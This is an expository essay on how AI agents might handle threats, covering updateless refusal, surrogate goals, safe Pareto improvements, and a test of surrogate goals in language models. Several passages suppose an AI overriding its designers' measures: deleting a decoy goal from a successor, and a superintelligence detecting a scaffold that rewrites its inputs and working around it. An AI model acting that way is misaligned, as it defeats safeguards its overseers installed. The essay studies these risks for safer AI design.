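Refusing is most dangerous when a threat targets what the AI values most. An agent that follows functional decision theory should refuse only if the chance of a mistaken threat is smaller than the demand divided by the threatened harm. If an AI that cares about preventing suffering faces a threat a billion times worse than the demand, it should refuse only if mistaken threats are rarer than one in a billion. Nobody could guarantee such accuracy, so the theory might recommend giving in to the threats its supporters most wanted to deter. An AI that refused anyway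 would have no protection if a threatener misjudged it or didn't care what it would do.

An updateless AI might not notice that refusing was a mistake. Suppose Bob's prior gives a refuser a 1% chance of facing a threat, but the true chance is 20%. By his prior, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs $1,000, so he refuses. At the true rate, refusing costs $2,000 on average. If he always judges policies by his original prior, he will keep refusing no matter how many threats people carry out.

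A threatener must also be able to see that the AI would refuse. The 2026 result by Duclaux and colleagues about programs that cooperate suggests why. If Bob could switch from refusing to paying without changing anything Alice observes, his refusal would give her no reason to leave him alone.

Tests on language models have not yet shown whether updateless refusal works. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is mainly about redirecting threats, and its default instructions are close to the causal rule. They tell a model to act only for its user, and to give in if ignoring a threat would be overwhelmingly harmful and the threatener is likely enough to carry it out. In one example, a company should pay a hacker $10,000 to keep its customer data private. In another, a parent should ignore a child who demands repayment of a $10 debt and threatens to ban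 television for a month. The instructions base the decision on what will happen if the model refuses now, but not on whether its willingness to pay is what attracted the hacker.

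## Surrogate goals as harmless targets for threats

An AI that refuses to give in to threats may still receive them, because a threatener can misjudge it or not care how it will respond. Several writers therefore proposed giving the AI an extra goal that its designers don't care about. They hoped threateners would target that goal instead of people, so that threats would be harmless even if carried out.

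### How knowing human values could backfire

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than an AI killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI is unlikely to cause one by accident, since an AI pursuing most simple goals would merely kill us. It would have to single out the things people dread more than death. But an AI that contained a complete statement of human values, V, would have that information, because a ranking of outcomes from best to worst also identifies the worst.

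Yudkowsky describes two ways this could end badly. A cosmic ray might flip the sign of the AI's goal, so that it maximised −V. Or the AI might be vulnerable to extortion, and the most effective threat would then be to bring about whatever V ranks lowest.

An obvious patch is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, adding a term W that makes the worst possible outcome a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extorter would threaten to write the string. Bostrom's cookies are also a deliberate addition to an AI's goals, but they would attract help rather than harm.

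Yudkowsky thinks the patch fails. The AI would realise that nobody would write the string if its goal didn't mention it. The best way to prevent the event would then be to leave W out of any successor's goal. One could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. W would then need a weight that made the AI put a little effort into preventing the event without neglecting everything else. That weight is hard to set, because W also has to look worse than anything in V to draw threats away.

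Yudkowsky preferred not to put full human values into an early AI. An AI built for a limited task could avoid every side effect that its operators hadn't approved, and treat death and anything worse than death as equally bad. An extorter would gain nothing by threatening it with torture instead of killing, and flipping the sign of its goal wouldn't make it seek torture either. This approach rules out CEV as a first AI's goal, along with any instruction to learn everything that people value.

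The same caution would not help against ordinary extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few changes away from one that destroys it. Far fewer designs lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay well away from them. But a capable AI could learn what people dread by reading their books, so the caution works only if that knowledge never becomes part of its goal. Anyone who later wants an AI to carry out CEV will need some other protection.

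### The platinum sphere

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this kind of decoy in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky thought of it independently. Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she would also hate it if anybody made a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A robber can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still hand over the money, since she would find the sphere horrendous, but if she refuses and he makes it, she will still be alive.

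Suppose Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to. Bob pays 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when he doesn't. Bob then adopts the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money, and takes a threat to burn it exactly as seriously as the original threat.

| | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
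| Alice threatens Bob's money | $10,400 | $5,400 |
| Alice threatens to burn her own $500 | $10,400 | $9,400 |

Bob still loses $600 on average, because he pays as often as before. The surrogate goal saves him the other $4,000 and costs Alice nothing, so she has no reason to object, but she also has no reason to switch threats. Bob could give her a reason to switch by caring slightly more about the surrogate, so that burning $499 has the same effect on him. He could also become slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this might hurt him if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal and threatens his $10,000 anyway.

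One of Baumann's four requirements for a good surrogate goal is that it should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Hating platinum spheres of one exact size makes no difference to ordinary life, because such spheres almost never occur. A goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat would interfere even less, but the AI would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade.

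Threateners should also have no reason to attack both goals together. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would attack both at once. Even if the two goals have nothing in common, someone who wants to raise the stakes might threaten both to kill the target and to make the sphere. Baumann proposes that the badness of a sphere grow without limit as its size increases, so that a threatener who wants more leverage would threaten to make a bigger one instead.

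The third requirement is credibility. If the robber thinks the story about the sphere is a trick, he will threaten the woman's life, and she is no better off. Once she really hates the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, since telling people invites threats. She should therefore announce the change before she makes it. An AI could have the surrogate goal from the start, and threateners might be able to confirm this by simulating it. Otherwise, Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, credibility conflicts with non-interference. People infer what others want from what they do, and someone who never does anything about platinum spheres doesn't seem to mind them.

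Finally, the surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it makes them less profitable, threateners may attack the original goal to punish anyone who adopts the surrogate. If it makes them more profitable, it encourages extortion. This balance is hard to maintain because the price of platinum might change, or a threatener might know something the target doesn't about the resources it needs to carry out a threat. The target can allow for such surprises by making the surrogate easier to threaten than it needs to be, but this weakens the target's bargaining position.

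*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the cost of doing so with the Nash bargaining solution. If a fully credible threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, the target pays (*T* − *C*)/2. Bob would pay Alice $4,750 under this rule. If he chose a surrogate that cost her only $300 to attack, he would pay $4,850, because he loses 50 cents for every dollar he takes off her costs.

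Surrogate goals raise further problems when many agents adopt them. Suppose the woman's relatives also want her to live, and each of them picks a different meaningless object to hate. Threatening her with a sphere would upset only her, while a death threat would frighten the whole family, so the robber may prefer the death threat. If everyone picks the same object, a threat meant for one of them affects people who had no stake in the original dispute. Baumann would like surrogate goals to overlap exactly as much as the goals they protect, but doesn't know how agents could coordinate on this. Coordination would be even harder for AIs that can't communicate.

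In a more ambitious version, the agent adopts the goal of preventing something that would be wonderful by the standards of its original goal. A threatener who carried out the threat would then create a near-utopia by those standards. Baumann considers this version especially fragile.

### Whether the AI would keep the decoy

Baumann accepts part of Yudkowsky's objection. Once the woman hates the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to make it, perhaps by deleting the new goal or by adding yet another surrogate. Deleting it would do little to protect her from extortion, because the robber would go back to threatening her life, which she would mind losing about as much as she minds the sphere being made. Adding another surrogate is more tempting, and she would be tempted again after each one.

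Baumann's first reply is that the agent could commit herself to keeping the new goal, for example by caring about keeping it for its own sake. Treutlein pointed out that she might then be unable to change her goals if she later discovered a good reason to.

The second reply is that an updateless agent doesn't need to change its goals. It will respond to sphere threats as though the sphere mattered if that is the best policy for its existing goal, much as it pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. This answers the objection about extortion better than a commitment does, since there is no extra goal for the agent to delete. However, it doesn't protect against a flipped sign, because the agent's actual goal is still V.

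Stuart Armstrong suggested a different remedy for sign errors. Designers would choose two excellent outcomes, give one a utility of 1 and the other −1, and give everything else zero. Under certain assumptions, the AI would then bring about something excellent whether it maximised or minimised its utility. But designers who could specify two such outcomes precisely would already have solved much of the problem that CEV was supposed to solve.

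### Fighting a war without armies

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer defined mathematically in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe one is guaranteed to do this even if nobody can predict how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

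In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. Aliceland chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
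| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions raise one. That leaves only the four outcomes at the top left. If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The two parliaments can improve on this by jointly instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat conflicting demands as if they were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same four payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1.

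In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. The average payoff is then 0.75 by default and 1 under the new instruction. The parliaments don't need to know these figures, since the new instruction improves the war outcome and leaves the others unchanged.

Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, or the other country could send an army into an undefended country. As Oesterheld and Conitzer explain, each can submit a program that follows the new instruction if the other country's program is analogous and otherwise sends an army to demand the desert. Neither gains by submitting something else, as long as ordinary play would give each at least what it could guarantee itself.

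Sometimes only one side has to change. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and one wastes effort guarding it because the other is tempted to steal it. If the tempted robot's owner commits it not to steal, but has it value the outcomes as though it had stolen, the other robot can stop guarding. Bob's surrogate goal likewise requires only Bob to change, except that Alice must be willing to aim her threats at it.

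A safe Pareto improvement could also have prevented the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs, because it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. Each could keep insisting on its own bargaining solution, and they could settle the dispute with a simulated war whose result both had promised to honour.

The proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another in every case, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption is mild, but the second is less certain if the people who appoint the commissions know in advance that no war can follow.

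### The bandits who came unarmed

One critic illustrated the problem with a merchant's caravan and a group of bandits. By default, the bandits attack with weapons, the merchant gives in, and each side gets a payoff of 3. If the merchant resisted, each side would get −2. Suppose instead that the bandits agree to come unarmed, provided both sides act as if the bandits were armed. Giving in is then worth 4 to each side, while resisting is worth 9 to the merchant and −1 to the bandits. Each outcome is better for both sides than the same outcome with weapons.

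But a merchant who hears of the agreement will order the next caravan to resist. The bandits' payoff then falls from 3 to −1, and they would do better as farmers. If they were rangers who kept the forest free of monsters, their departure would hurt the merchant too. Nobody has to plan this, because if caravans that happen to be stubborn make more money, merchants will gradually come to use them.

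The usual answer is that an agent should take part only if the other side won't raise its demands as a result. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways of making this precise:

- An agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part.
- An agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

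The second condition is stricter. For example, someone might demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but might have demanded only 50% if they had known in advance that the other side wouldn't. The agenda leaves open which condition agents should insist on.

Oesterheld advises adopting surrogate goals before making other commitments. An AI that already dislikes burned money as much as real harm has no reason to become more reckless when its enemies threaten to burn money. This seems right for an AI whose designers leave all the bargaining to it. But the merchant in the example is a designer who does some of the bargaining, and a race to commit would pressure designers to make demands before they had thought about surrogate goals.

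Oesterheld has also pointed out that the original argument shows only that the parliaments' instruction is better than letting the commissions play the ordinary game, not that it is better than every other instruction. For example, Aliceland might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert no matter what.

### When agents would agree

Even agents that want a safe Pareto improvement may disagree about which one to use. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

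| Slot | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant holds out for its own user's favourite slot, the meeting never takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage in which the programs renegotiate. Each program works out what their original demands would lead to. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3 here, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their original demands.

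The main result is that, under certain assumptions about each side's beliefs, agents do at least as well if they are willing to renegotiate to this point. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient agreement, which is 1 in the example. An assistant that holds out for its favourite slot and ends up with slot 3 gets no more than if it had given in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness.

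This guarantee could prevent a catastrophe without settling who gets what. In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, they keep their incompatible demands but agree to fight for control without the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that nobody punishes an agent merely for being willing to renegotiate, that both sides commit independently, and that each can check how the other's program would have responded to a different opponent. Two distant superintelligences would have trouble making that check, as they would in most bargains that depend on reading code. According to the agenda, one of the paper's programs also needs repair, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and can therefore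 be exploited.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, find many more safe Pareto improvements by allowing payments. They use a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but never would, because swerving is always better for the second driver.

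The drivers agree to play the game on paper first and then act on the result. If the first driver wins on paper, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, leaving 5 for the first and 3 for the second. Similar arrangements cover the other results, so that every payoff moves halfway towards 5. Each driver gets −2 for a crash and 4 if both swerve. The drivers' incentives keep the same structure, so they should play exactly as they would have on the road.

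Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside party a contract that pays according to how the paper game ends. With such contracts, an improvement exists in essentially every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, their methods produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, especially when players could pay each other. These additions only apply to AIs that share a world, because minds that can never meet cannot pay each other or sell contracts.

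The agenda also raises the concern that people might rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the surviving AI would have nobody to ask and could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for this case would be easy to add.

### A test with burned money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* was the first attempt to build surrogate goals into language models. It used the same surrogate goal as Bob in the example above, preventing threateners from burning their own money.

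The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, David, a restaurant owner, has refused to buy a listing from a fraudulent business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend a certain amount of money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. A model with the right surrogate goal should be as likely to advise David to give in to the second threat as to the first.

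The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded. Some seemed inclined never to give in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore gave them detailed instructions about when to give in. The experiment measured whether a model could carry its behaviour over from one kind of threat to another, without assessing whether that behaviour was wise.

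*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* compares four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train GPT-3.5 further on surrogate threats paired with responses to the matching ordinary threats.
- **Three steps.** A controlling program, or scaffold, consults the model in three separate conversations. In the first, the model decides whether somebody is threatening to burn money. In the second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it responds to the rewritten threat.
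- **Three steps with a trained translator.** A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 does the rewriting.

The conversations are separate so that the model has no information that it is responding to a surrogate threat. With that information, it might refuse to give in on the grounds that burned money does the user no harm.

To score a method, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat. They calculated the difference between the rate at which the model gave in to the surrogate threat and the rate at which it had originally given in to the ordinary one, then squared it. Rates of 12 in 20 and 8 in 20, for example, would give 0.04. They then subtracted the amount expected from chance alone, which could make a score slightly negative. An average score of 0.001 would mean that the two rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

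Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers could use only 55 of its 101 scenarios for the three-step method. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses also worked better than fine-tuning it on those of the more capable GPT-4.

The researchers also checked whether each method changed anything it should have left alone. They tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash, as well as pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

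| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on surrogate threats | poor | best | close second |
| Response to ordinary threats | changed | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Response to pointless threats | varied by model | good | good |
| Typical change when money might burn without a threat | just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | about 9 points | 1 to 5 points |
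| Scores on general ability tests | much lower for some models | little or no change | little or no change |

Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests with the surrogate-goal prompt, mainly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. But the prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more questions about its own attitudes. The researchers preferred the three-step method overall. It matched the original behaviour almost as well as fine-tuning, and it gives the model every input unchanged unless the input is a surrogate threat.

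These results show that designers can meet Baumann's first requirement fairly well, at least for simple threats with two possible answers. Outside the experiment, David might call the police or run advertisements to counter the rumours, and the equivalent response to burned money isn't obvious. A threat might also involve a third party whom the surrogate version leaves out.

The experiment did not test credibility, because the threateners were only characters in a text. No AI had to decide whether to threaten David's restaurant or its own money, so the results can't show that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. They also have no bearing on Yudkowsky's objection, since the models had no opportunity to remove the goal.

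A superintelligence would have such an opportunity, and the three-step method looks particularly vulnerable because it depends on the model not knowing what the scaffold is doing. A superintelligence might notice that something was rewriting its messages, work out why, and respond to the real threat instead. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but training GPT-3.5 on a few dozen scenarios is weak evidence of what goals a far more capable system would keep. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans further tests on current models, although it is unsure how well the evidence will apply to future ones.

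An AI could prove to other AIs on Earth that it has a surrogate goal by showing them its code or training record. A distant superintelligence would have to infer the goal from general principles, so a surrogate that is easy to guess would work better. Baumann chose a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across because something that specific would never interfere with the AI's other goals, but this also makes it very hard to guess.
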